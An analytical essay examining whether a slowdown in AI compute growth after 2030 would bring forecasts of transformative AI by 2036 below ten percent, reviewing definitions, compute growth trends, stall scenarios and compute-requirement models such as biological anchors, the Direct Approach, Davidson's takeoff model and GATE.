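# A slowdown in AI compute growth after 2030 and the probability of transformative AI by 2036

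## The claim and the terms it uses

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many forecasts of when it might arrive are based on the growth of compute, the computing power used to develop AI models, and especially of frontier compute, the computing power used to develop the most capable models of the day. The compute used in notable frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year since 2010, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Forecasters who assume similar growth will continue often estimate a substantial chance of transformative AI within ten years.

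One claim is that compute growth would have to stall after 2030 for transformative AI to be less than ten percent likely by the end of 2036, and that nothing else would bring every forecast below ten percent. This claim is hard to assess as it stands because forecasters use similar words for different events.

### Transformative AI, AGI and automated AI research

The term "transformative AI" comes from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that now operates as Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave it two definitions on the foundation's behalf. The short one is AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". The longer one sets out three ways to qualify:

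- AI that could do, unaided, all the work of human scientists in developing some technology that goes on to drive such a transition
- AI that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or another technology with AI at its centre that itself drives such a transition.

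The first two concern what AI could do. Karnofsky noted that AI able to do a scientist's work unaided might in practice work alongside scientists, so a system could count as transformative before anyone had put it to full use. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, wrote that the industrial revolution may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810, when most of its effects still lay ahead. The foundation's forecast likewise concerned developments that would guarantee a change of that size. Muehlhauser also found that most readers underestimated the size, tending to think of the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. He meant a change larger than the Black Death or the two world wars, judged by six historical measures of human empowerment and well-being.

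Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, uses a measurable definition in *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* (2023). The year of transformative AI is the first year after 2022 in which world output exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30 percent. To cover cases that output figures might miss, a year also qualifies if world energy consumption exceeds its previous peak by the same percentage or if fewer than one billion people remain alive. This definition dates AI's effect on the world, so it can give a later year than Karnofsky's for the same technology. A forecaster who expects factories, laws and habits to change slowly could put the two dates several years apart.

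Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a narrower concept than transformative AI. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, defined it as one or more programs that match or beat every human at almost all mental work and cost no more than a person would. Such AGI would very probably be transformative, but AI could be transformative without it. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), Karnofsky described a system he called PASTA, or "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". It would do everything that people now do to speed up science and technology, but might still fall short of a human in other respects. Epoch AI's overview page, *The future of AI*, treats AGI and transformative AI as two names for the same threshold.

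Automated AI research is narrower still. It means that AI can do the work of the people who build AI: writing code, designing experiments and deciding which to run. Several recent models forecast this milestone and then estimate how long the rest of science and the economy would take to follow. That estimate matters because writing software needs few of the laboratories, robots and factories that a second industrial revolution would presumably need.

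A 2017 survey of 352 AI researchers shows how much a forecast can depend on the event chosen. Karnofsky reported in *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* that the median respondent expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by about 2061. Researchers asked about the full automation of all occupations gave a median of about 2138, and the median for the automation of AI research was about 2104. The 2104 date makes little sense beside the 2061 date, since AI research is one of the tasks that human workers do. Karnofsky concluded that the respondents had not thought very hard. The survey is now old, but forecasts of different events are still hard to compare.

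### Training compute, algorithmic progress and effective compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model. Each operation is a FLOP. Developers can increase training compute by buying more or better chips, or by running them for longer.

They can also get more out of the same operations. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho describes this as reducing the training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. The usual name for it is algorithmic progress, though Ho thinks the name misleading because much of the gain may come from better training data. Effective compute combines the two:

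effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a base year

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites estimates that OpenAI used about 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP to train its language model GPT-2 in 2019 and 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4 in 2023, an increase of roughly 10,000 times. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year over those four years, the efficiency gain was 3⁴, or about 80 times, and effective compute grew by 10,000 × 80, or about 800,000 times. On that assumption, a developer using 2019 methods would have needed some 80 times GPT-4's actual training compute to produce a model as good.

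The factor of three is the weak part of this calculation. Ho's best guess for the current rate, counting all stages of training, is about ten times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks the rate directly by looking for newer models that match an older model's ability with less compute. The compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median around 10, though the paper rates the method as quite unreliable because of a lack of data. At ten times a year, efficiency would grow 10,000-fold over the four years in the example, compared with 80-fold at the slower rate.

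The multiplication also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but some algorithms save more as training runs get larger. In experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If most algorithmic progress is like this, part of it results from growing compute and would slow if compute stopped growing. But the experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the paper's conclusions about modern models depend on extrapolating the results to training runs 100,000 times larger.

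Scaling laws connect these quantities to a forecast. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that gives a model's prediction error as a function of its size, data and training compute. It is usually a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same fraction of the remaining reducible error. This error measures how well a model predicts text, so a forecaster needs a further assumption to estimate whether the model could do a scientist's job.

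### Where "ten percent by 2036" comes from

The threshold comes from a May 2016 post in which Karnofsky put the likelihood of transformative AI within the next 20 years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". By the first part he meant that he was fairly, though not highly, confident that a thorough investigation would arrive at ten percent or more. His 20 years end in May 2036. By 2019 Muehlhauser was restating the claim as a chance of ten percent or more "by 2036". Davidson used the end of 2036, explaining in a footnote that he chose the date to allow comparison with Karnofsky's statement.

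Karnofsky presented the figure as a judgement. It drew on conversations with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei (who now heads the AI company Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With other researchers, they had tried to list the core problems that AI had yet to solve. The list did not look especially long, none of its items clearly required decades of trial and error, and the participants' own odds pointed to ten percent or higher. Karnofsky wrote that he could identify no solid justification for a figure below ten percent. He said that a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems, or lower odds from the advisers, would have given him one. As a secondary matter, he would have thought quite differently if expert surveys had pointed to much later dates, or if hardware trends had shown computers to be several decades from matching the processing power of a human brain. Computing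 power therefore played a minor part in the original reasoning.

Compute had a much larger place in Karnofsky's forecast in 2021 than it had five years earlier. In *AI Timelines*, he gave "more than a 10% chance we'll see transformative AI within 15 years", about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He had loosened his definition to "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". In a companion essay, he tied the same figures to something "PASTA-like enough" to count. The method he found most informative estimated how much compute it would take to train a model as large as a human brain, and when someone could afford it.

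One of the methods in Karnofsky's own summary, Davidson's, gave less than ten percent. Davidson deliberately set aside all evidence about how close AI had come to AGI. He treated years of effort, researchers' time and growth in compute as repeated trials, each of which could have produced AGI but had not. His central estimate for AGI by the end of 2036 was 8 percent, and inputs he found plausible gave 1 to 18 percent. Karnofsky observed that such forecasts should, if anything, understate the chance of PASTA, which is an easier target than AGI.

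Karnofsky also conceded that no robust expert consensus supported the ten percent claim, though he knew of none that contradicted it. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* criticised both his numbers and how he communicated them. According to an update to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, there was scepticism about short timelines in 2025, but in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, meaning a runaway improvement of AI by AI. Karnofsky had to defend ten percent in 2016 against readers who thought it too high, but anyone who gives a lower figure now has to explain what the faster forecasts get wrong.

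### The argument in four premises

The forecasts at issue belong to three families.

- Some forecasters set a computing requirement for transformative AI and project spending, chip prices and algorithms forward to find when a developer could meet it.
- Others extrapolate time horizons, a time horizon being the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a stated success rate.
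- Others model a feedback loop in which AI does a growing share of AI research and so speeds up the improvement of AI.

A stall is a slowdown in which compute grows no faster than chips get cheaper.

1. All these models assume that frontier compute keeps growing.
2. A stall after 2030 would bring each of them below ten percent by 2036.
3. Nothing else would do that to all of them.
4. Limits on electric power, chips or capital could cause such a stall.

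*Conclusion:* confidence in a figure below ten percent can be no greater than confidence in a stall.

Each premise could be false even if the others are true. A model that reached transformative AI on a fixed stock of chips would be a counterexample to premise 1. Premise 2 needs a separate argument for each family. For time horizons, one starting point is that horizons must grow in proportion to compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives this from a model that rules out software improving itself without more hardware. Premise 3 covers every other possible cause, such as a much higher computing requirement or a ban on large training runs. Existing forecasts of slower growth support premise 4. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts a slowdown because large data centres take longer to build,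 and *Slowdown After 2028* projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029.

Let S be the event that compute stalls after 2030, and B the event that every forecast, once corrected for what happens to compute and everything else, is below ten percent. By premise 3, B cannot happen without S, so the probability of B is no higher than the probability of S, which is the conclusion. By premise 2, S is sufficient for B. The conclusion depends on premise 3 but not on premise 2, though without premise 2 a stall might not be enough to bring every forecast below ten percent. Premise 1 explains why compute should matter to all the models, and premise 4 is meant to show that a stall is a realistic possibility.

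"Confidence in a figure below ten percent" also differs from holding such a figure oneself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the forecasts of transformative AI by 2036 average 5 percent if compute stalls and 40 percent if it does not. Someone who thinks a stall 30 percent likely has 30 percent confidence in the lower figure, but their own probability of transformative AI by 2036 is 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 40, or 29.5 percent. It would be below ten percent only if they thought a stall at least 86 percent likely.

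## What counts as a stall, and which part of a forecast it can change

A forecaster who assumes that compute will keep growing may mean any of four quantities: the largest training run, the R&D compute of one developer, the world's stock of AI chips, or the computing power of the chips sold each year. R&D compute covers experiments, automated research and training, but not serving customers. These quantities have grown at different rates, and a limit on one may not affect the others.

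### Current growth rates

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4 to 6, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 model, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Little is known about the size of training runs after early 2025, so the recent trend is less certain than the earlier one.

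The best figures for a single developer come from OpenAI, the only leading developer to disclose its computing capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of data centre power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into the equivalent of about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. That is a 17-fold increase in two years, or roughly fourfold a year. These totals include serving customers, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 and a smaller share in 2024, so its R&D compute grew somewhat more slowly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) suggested another year of roughly fourfold growth for both OpenAI and Anthropic.

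The world's stock of AI chips, measured in H100 equivalents, tripled in 2025. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of that year, but perhaps only 12 to 16 million were running, because data centres need three to six months to install new chips. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the stock had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022.

The total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

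| Quantity | Recent growth per year | Use in forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 5 times | Forecasts that set a computing requirement |
| One developer's R&D compute | Somewhat under 4 times (OpenAI) | Models of AI speeding up AI research; time-horizon forecasts that allow for compute |
| World stock of AI chips | 3 times (2025) | Limit on what one developer can obtain |
| Computing power of chips sold | 2.5 times | Future growth of the stock |

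A forecast that sets a computing requirement compares it with the largest training run a developer could carry out. Models of AI speeding up AI research use R&D compute as an input, because experiments and automated researchers need chips too. Forecasts that only extend the trend in time horizons need no compute figure. Whitfill and colleagues added one by reconstructing OpenAI's R&D compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, partly guessing which chips it used and at what price.

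Counting operations may also understate how much research AI agents can do. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

Sales of computing power and the stock in use can grow at different rates for years. Suppose sales have grown by a factor of 2.5 a year for some time. Spending on chips then goes flat, but each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power as the year before, so sales grow by a factor of 1.4 a year. Those sales are still large compared with the stock built up from earlier, smaller sales. If all the old chips stay in use, the stock grows by a factor of 1.84 in the first year of flat spending, 1.64 in the second and 1.55 in the third. Flat spending therefore takes several years to produce a stall in the stock.

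### Where the growth comes from

The size of a training run is the product of four factors:

training compute = spending on chips × price-performance × share of chips used × length of run

Spending is what the developer has paid for its computing hardware, and price-performance is the computing power each dollar buys. The share is the proportion of that hardware used for the run. A full calculation also includes utilisation, the proportion of the chips' rated speed that they achieve. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* assumes 40 percent utilisation.

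In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research multiplied spending growth of 2.6 times a year by price-performance growth of 1.35 times, which gives training compute growth of about 3.5 times a year. He left out the length of training runs because they seemed unlikely to get any longer. Epoch AI's latest figures show the cost of a training run growing 3.5 times a year and chip performance per dollar growing 1.49 times. Multiplying these gives 5.2 times a year, close to the measured growth of 5 times. This is higher than Greenblatt's result partly because longer runs cost more, so growth in the cost of a run already includes growth in its length.

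*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing power of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5 times a year, and attributed this to yearly 1.6-fold increases in both the number of chips and the performance of each chip. Growth at single sites has since been faster. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3 times a year. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5.

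A comment on *Slowdown After 2028* proposed a different breakdown, which starts from chip production instead of money:

training compute = efficiency per unit of chip area × chip area produced × share of chips used × length of run

Dean (2025) made a projection of this kind in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*. Through 2027, chip efficiency would improve 1.35x a year and chip production would grow 1.65x a year, so the world's compute would grow about 2.25x a year. The leading developer's share of that compute would grow 1.5x a year, so its own compute would grow 3.4x a year. Dean expected production growth to slow to about 1.25x a year after 2027, once AI chips took up enough of the world's chipmaking capacity.

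The two breakdowns describe the same chips and should agree, but each makes different errors easy to miss. A forecaster who starts from spending can assume purchases of chips that no factory could make, or mistake a change in chip designers' profit margins for a change in technology. One who starts from production can assume chips that nobody could afford. In the same discussion, the commenter expected long-run growth of 1.3 times a year in production and 1.2 times in efficiency, or 1.56 times combined, compared with Nesov's 1.4. Spending growth of about 11 percent a year would account for the difference.

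### Factors that can grow only once

A developer's share of the world's chips cannot exceed 100 percent. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used about 20 to 30 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding the frontier AI divisions of Google and Meta probably brings the total to less than half. In an example from Epoch AI, the two leading developers together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. After that, their compute can grow little faster than the world's.

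The length of training runs has a looser limit. Run length has grown about 1.4 times a year and would reach a full year around 2029, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Much longer runs make little sense under current conditions, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms and may finish a better model first. If run length had stayed fixed, training compute would have grown 3.2 times a year instead of 4.8. This limit affects forecasts that use the largest training run, but not those that use R&D compute, because chips that finish one run can start another.

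Lower profit margins are another one-time gain. Nesov estimated that removing the avoidable margins on chips would cut the cost of a training system by at most about 60 percent, which is equivalent to less than three years of growth at 1.4 times a year.

A developer could also use some of these gains during a stall. The case against training runs longer than a year is weaker when chips, algorithms and budgets are improving slowly, and Epoch AI also considered a limit of three years. Extending the largest run from one year to three would triple its compute, which is more than three years of growth at 1.4 times a year would provide, but the model would be finished two years later. A developer that used half its chips to serve customers could double its R&D compute by moving those chips to research, but it would lose the revenue that helps pay for them. A stall in the world's compute might therefore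 take a few years to become a stall in frontier compute.

### Four cases for growth after 2030

Four cases cover most of the range between present growth and none. In each, a leading developer's R&D compute follows the forecaster's own assumption through 2030, then grows at the stated rate. The largest training run uses a constant share of that compute.

| Growth per year | Growth over 2031–36 | Time to grow tenfold | Change in spending needed each year |
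|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | about 4,100 times | 1.7 years | nearly triples |
| 2 times | 64 times | 3.3 years | rises by about 43 percent |
| 1.4 times (a stall) | 7.5 times | 6.8 years | none |
| No growth | none | never | falls by about 29 percent |

The last column assumes that price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4 each year and that the developer rents its compute, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, at prices that follow the cost of chips. A company that buys and keeps its chips could grow its compute faster at first on flat spending, for the reason given above. For its compute to stall at the start of 2031, its spending would have to level off some years earlier or fall sharply.

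Doubling compute every year would be a severe slowdown by recent standards, but it would still add almost two orders of magnitude in six years, compared with slightly less than one in a stall. The difference matters because people often describe both as the end of scaling.

The figure of 1.4 for a stall is approximate. Chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, but unevenly. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Longer-run estimates are between 1.3 and 1.4. Performance per dollar could also depend on spending, since chip designers fund research from their sales. If flat sales led them to cut that research, growth would fall from a factor of 1.4 a year towards none.

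### The lag between compute and progress

AI progress would probably slow later than compute growth. Another comment on *Slowdown After 2028* estimated that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. The comment is very probably by Greenblatt, whose Redwood Research post suggests the same lag of two to three years and refers to an earlier discussion of it.

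The commenter gives two reasons. First, developers take time to learn how to use much larger computers, because they have to build the infrastructure, avoid spoiling the training run and find enough data. They could therefore keep improving their models for a while on hardware they already had. Second, researchers with a fixed stock of chips would keep finding better algorithms and would run into diminishing returns only gradually. The commenter guesses, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding both compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve.

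The model used by Whitfill and colleagues offers a rough check. It describes algorithmic progress with the equation

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the compute available for experiments. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up progress, and β measures how much harder improvements become as algorithms get better. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate.

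Whitfill and colleagues treat this adjustment as immediate because its half-life is only months at present growth rates. They expect the half-life to be slightly longer in a slowdown. In a stall it would be much longer, because it is inversely proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If λ is 1, the half-life is about six months when compute grows by a factor of 4 each year, and about two years when it grows by a factor of 1.4.

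According to the equation, if compute growth drops suddenly from 4 times to 1.4 times a year, the rate of algorithmic progress halves in about 14 months if λ is 1 and 28 months if λ is 0.5. If compute stops growing entirely, the rate halves in about 9 and 17 months, respectively. These times are shorter than the comment's estimate, but they leave out the time needed to train and release a model.

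The equation also covers only algorithms, but effective compute depends on training compute too. Growth from training compute would slow as soon as the largest runs stopped growing quickly, unless developers were still learning to use the hardware they had. A lag of two to three years for AI progress as a whole is therefore plausible but may be too long.

With such a lag, a stall that begins at the start of 2031 would leave progress near its earlier pace until the start of 2033 or 2034. It would have its full effect only in the last three or four years through 2036. A stall would have to begin in 2028 or 2029 to slow progress throughout 2031–36.

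### The timing formula

A stall after 2030 also cannot change what happens before it. Let P(2030) be the probability that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030, and let q be the probability that it arrives in 2031–36 if it has not come before. Then

P(2036) = P(2030) + (1 − P(2030)) × q

A stall after 2030 can lower q, the probability that transformative AI arrives by 2036 if it hasn't arrived by 2030, but not P(2030), the probability that it arrives by 2030. For the total probability by 2036 to stay below ten percent, q must be less than (0.10 − P(2030)) / (1 − P(2030)).

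Here q is the probability that transformative AI arrives by 2036 if it has not arrived by 2030. For the 2036 forecast to stay below 10 percent, q must be below 5.3 percent if P(2030) is 5 percent, and below 2.2 percent if P(2030) is 8 percent. If P(2030) is 12 percent, no later stall can keep the forecast below 10 percent, because it has already passed that level before the stall begins.

This calculation treats the stall only as a cause of slower progress. A stall could also be evidence about earlier progress, since investors are more likely to stop raising their spending if AI has disappointed them. Someone who learned today that a stall was coming might therefore reasonably lower P(2030) as well. A forecaster who reached 2031 without transformative AI would set P(2030) to zero, and could then accept any q below ten percent. Neither adjustment shows that the stall prevented an earlier arrival.

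The lag makes the limit on q harder to meet. Suppose P(2030) is 5 percent and, without a stall, transformative AI has a 5 percent chance of arriving in each later year if it has not already arrived. The total probability by the end of 2036 is then about 30 percent. If a stall at the start of 2031 immediately cut the yearly chance to 1.25 percent, the total would be 12 percent. With a two-year lag it would be about 18 percent, and with a three-year lag about 22 percent.

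Even a stall that reduced the yearly chance to zero after the lag might not keep the total below ten percent. If P(2030) is 5 percent, the yearly chance during the lag must be below about 2.7 percent for a two-year lag, or about 1.8 percent for a three-year lag.

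## Forecasts that set a computing requirement for transformative AI

Forecasts in the first family start from an estimate of how much effective compute training transformative AI would take, usually a probability distribution spanning many orders of magnitude. Forecasters also project the effective compute of the largest training run in each future year. The probability of transformative AI by 2036 is the share of the distribution that lies below the projection for 2036.

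Early forecasts of this kind compared the speed of computers with the number of operations a brain performs each second. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, recounts that Hans Moravec used this comparison in 1988 to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted around 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. Later models estimate the total number of operations needed to train an AI, which is much larger.

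### Requirements based on the brain

The best-known of these models comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report for Open Philanthropy. In the AXRP podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that would make the economy grow ten times faster, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. That is about 32 percent growth a year, close to the 30 percent in Epoch AI's definition.

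Cotra had no direct evidence of how much compute such an AI would need, so she started from four biological quantities: the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, the brain's computing power, the information in the human genome, and the computation performed over all of evolution. The four resulting estimates all depend on how many operations a brain is estimated to perform each second, and they differ widely. The lifetime estimate is only about 10²⁴ FLOP, less than developers used for GPT-4. For an AI the size of a brain, the estimate also depends on whether the AI must learn to plan over seconds, weeks or years. Cotra took a weighted average of these possibilities. Epoch AI later used 10^36.5 FLOP as a rough central value, with a range from 10³³ to 10⁴¹.

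*Transformative AI and Compute* sets out the supply side. Cotra modelled chip prices, spending and algorithms as three curves that grow exponentially and then level off:

- The price of a FLOP halves every two and a half years, and levels off after falling by six orders of magnitude by 2100.
- Spending on the largest training run rises to as much as 1 percent of the largest economy's output.
- Better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three years, up to a total gain of one to five orders of magnitude.

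According to Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, the forecast gave a probability of about 46 percent that a developer could afford the necessary compute by 2050. Karnofsky's *Where AI forecasting stands today*, on Cold Takes, summarised the forecast as more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2055 and about 80 percent by 2100. These dates refer to when a developer could afford the compute, and building the AI would take longer.

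Effective compute has since grown much faster than Cotra assumed. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports observed growth of 10.7 times a year, compared with her assumed 3.6 times. Most of the error was in algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30 percent a year but which improved by about 200 percent. Her main source had measured the fall in compute needed to match a 2012 image classifier. That was an easy task by 2019, and later research found much faster progress on harder ones. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

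She revised her forecast in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) to about 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 50 percent by 2040. Because her forecast gives 15 percent by 2030, a slowdown after that year could not bring the 2036 figure below 10 percent. Some of that 15 percent was for years that have now passed, so someone starting from her 2022 forecast today should lower it a little.

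Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute replaced several inputs to Cotra's model with 2022 forecasts from superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. This lowered the model's probability of transformative AI by 2070 to 35 percent. By 2023, new data had already contradicted some of those forecasts.

### A requirement based on scaling laws

Epoch AI's Direct Approach (2023) bases its forecast on how much text an AI can write before an expert can reliably tell it from a human expert's work, rather than on comparisons with the human brain. If experts couldn't reliably tell an AI's full scientific papers from those of human scientists, the AI could probably do much of a scientist's job.

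A scaling law relates a model's training compute to its prediction error. The lower the remaining error, the more text an ideal judge needs to tell the model's writing from a person's. Epoch AI's staff guessed that a transformative model would have to write between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens (fragments of words) without a human judge detecting it. A typical scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens. The staff also guessed that a human judge needs about 53 times as much text as an ideal one. At the midpoint of these guesses, the model would have to go undetected by an ideal judge for about 400 tokens. The scaling law then gives the compute needed to train such a model.

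Epoch AI regarded the result as a soft upper bound, because some ways of automating reasoning may take less compute than imitating human writing. It therefore cut the gap in orders of magnitude between each requirement and 10²⁵ FLOP by two sevenths, so a requirement of 10³² FLOP became 10³⁰.

With default settings, the model gives a 57 percent chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 85 percent by 2050, with a median of 2029. Its figure for 2036 must therefore be at least 57 percent. The model gave a 10 percent chance by 2025, and ruling out arrival by then lowers the 2030 figure to about 52 percent. Epoch AI did not present these numbers as its overall view, and in another article from 2023 it argued for a 47 percent chance before 2043. Epoch AI called the judges' speed perhaps the most subjective input in the model, since nobody had reliable data on how quickly trained people spot a machine's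 writing.

### Requirements for automating the economy

Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2023) replaced the single threshold with a range. In his central estimate, AI would need 10³⁶ effective FLOP to do every task in the economy and 10³² to do 20 percent of them. As AI advances between those two points in the model, it attracts more investment and speeds up research on chips and algorithms. The model's original settings gave full automation in about 2040.

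*Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, published in 2025, changed two inputs to Davidson's model. It raised the annual growth of effective compute from a factor of 2.5 to about 12, the rate observed in recent years, which alone moved the date to late 2034. It also lowered the compute requirement, based on an estimate that AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. The best systems then had about 10²⁷ effective FLOP, and Davidson had assumed that going from 1 percent to full automation takes six orders of magnitude more, so full automation would need about 2 × 10³². The lower requirement alone gave 2032, and the two changes together gave late 2028. The average across the update's more cautious and more aggressive settings was about 2030. The AI Futures Project reports that Davidson's model, with newer data, gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

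*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, takes its default requirement of 10^36.5 from Cotra but calculates investment within the model. An imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research to maximize people's benefit from consumption over time. With the default settings, expanding the stock of compute by half in a year costs 3.75 times as much per chip as a small purchase, and doubling it costs ten times as much per chip. The AI Futures Project reports that GATE's median settings give AGI in 2034.

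That date is hard to take literally. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, calls some of the model's predictions unrealistic, including that the world would immediately devote 20 percent of its output to AI. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* attributes the high investment to the potential return, since workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year and fully automated AI could capture much of it. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a critical review, points out that the world economy grows 23 percent in 2027 in the default scenario.

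GATE also makes the date too late by counting algorithmic gains only from 2025, although Cotra's requirement was for 2020 algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year between 2020 and 2025, her requirement of 10^36.5 should have fallen to about 10^34.1. This excessive requirement partly offsets the excessive investment, but it is unclear which matters more.

### How much growth the models assume after 2030

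A weak form of Premise 1 holds for these models. In all of them, compute keeps growing after 2030, but none simply extends the recent growth trend through 2036.

| Model | Requirement in effective FLOP | Growth assumed around 2031–36 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | about 10^36.5, with a very wide range | 1.3 to 1.6 orders of magnitude from chip prices and algorithms, plus growth in spending | above 10% by 2036 |
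| Direct Approach (2023) | a distribution from a scaling law | spending near its ceiling, while chips and algorithms improve | 57% by 2030 |
| Davidson, original (2023) | 10³⁶ | about 2.5 times a year in effective compute at the start, changing with investment and automation | about 2040 |
| Davidson, updated (2025) | 2 × 10³² | below the recent 12 times a year | about 2030 |
| GATE (2025) | 10^36.5 | no fixed rate; the planner chooses | 2034 |

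The Direct Approach comes closest to already including a stall. Spending on the largest training run starts at $61 million in 2023 and grows roughly 2.5 to 3.5 times a year, up to a ceiling of between 0.0137 and 1.46 percent of world output. At the middle of both ranges, spending reaches its ceiling of a little under $200 billion in about 2030 or 2031. It then grows only as fast as the world economy, about 2 percent a year, and compute grows little faster than chips improve. Despite this near-stall, the forecast probability of transformative AI by 2036 is far above ten percent, because more than half of the probability comes by 2030. With the slower spending growth that Epoch AI assumed until October 2023, spending would not reach the ceiling until about 2040.

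The 2025 update to Davidson's model slows compute growth from 2025 onwards, because a single developer's spending would approach $1 trillion soon after 2030 if it kept growing at recent rates. The update also slows algorithmic progress, by half as much. In GATE, a date of 2034 implies fast growth throughout. GATE's default settings let extra computing while an AI is running replace up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute, so the largest training run must reach about 10³⁴ effective FLOP. Reaching that level by 2034 from 5 × 10²⁵ in 2025 requires average growth of about seven or eight times a year.

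### A worked example of a stall

The effect of a stall depends on how many orders of magnitude of effective compute it removes between the end of 2030 and the end of 2036. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, that adds 2.9 orders of magnitude over the six years.

- If compute grows 4 times a year, it adds another 3.6, for a total of about 6.5.
- If compute stalls at 1.4 times a year, it adds 0.9, for a total of about 3.7.
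- If the stall also slows algorithms in proportion, because researchers need compute for experiments, algorithms improve only 1.3 times a year. The total is about 1.6.

The second case assumes that algorithms do not depend on compute at all, and the third assumes that they depend on it completely and without delay. The truth is probably somewhere in between.

To turn these totals into probabilities, we assume for illustration that the logarithm of the compute requirement is normally distributed, with a mean four orders of magnitude above the effective compute of the largest run at the end of 2030 and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. This is close to GATE's default, which is centred on 10^36.5 FLOP. Effective compute would reach about 10^32.6 FLOP by the end of 2030, roughly four orders of magnitude lower, if the largest run grows 4 times a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP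 in mid-2025 and algorithms improve 3 times a year.

The calculation assumes that transformative AI arrives as soon as a training run meets the requirement. Since transformative AI has not arrived, the calculation excludes any requirement that the largest run on this path would have met by the end of 2026. The last three columns give the total probability that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2036.

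| Requirement distribution | By end of 2030 | Compute grows 4 times a year | Stall, algorithms unaffected | Stall, algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 4 above the 2030 level, standard deviation 3 | 9% | 79% | 46% | 21% |
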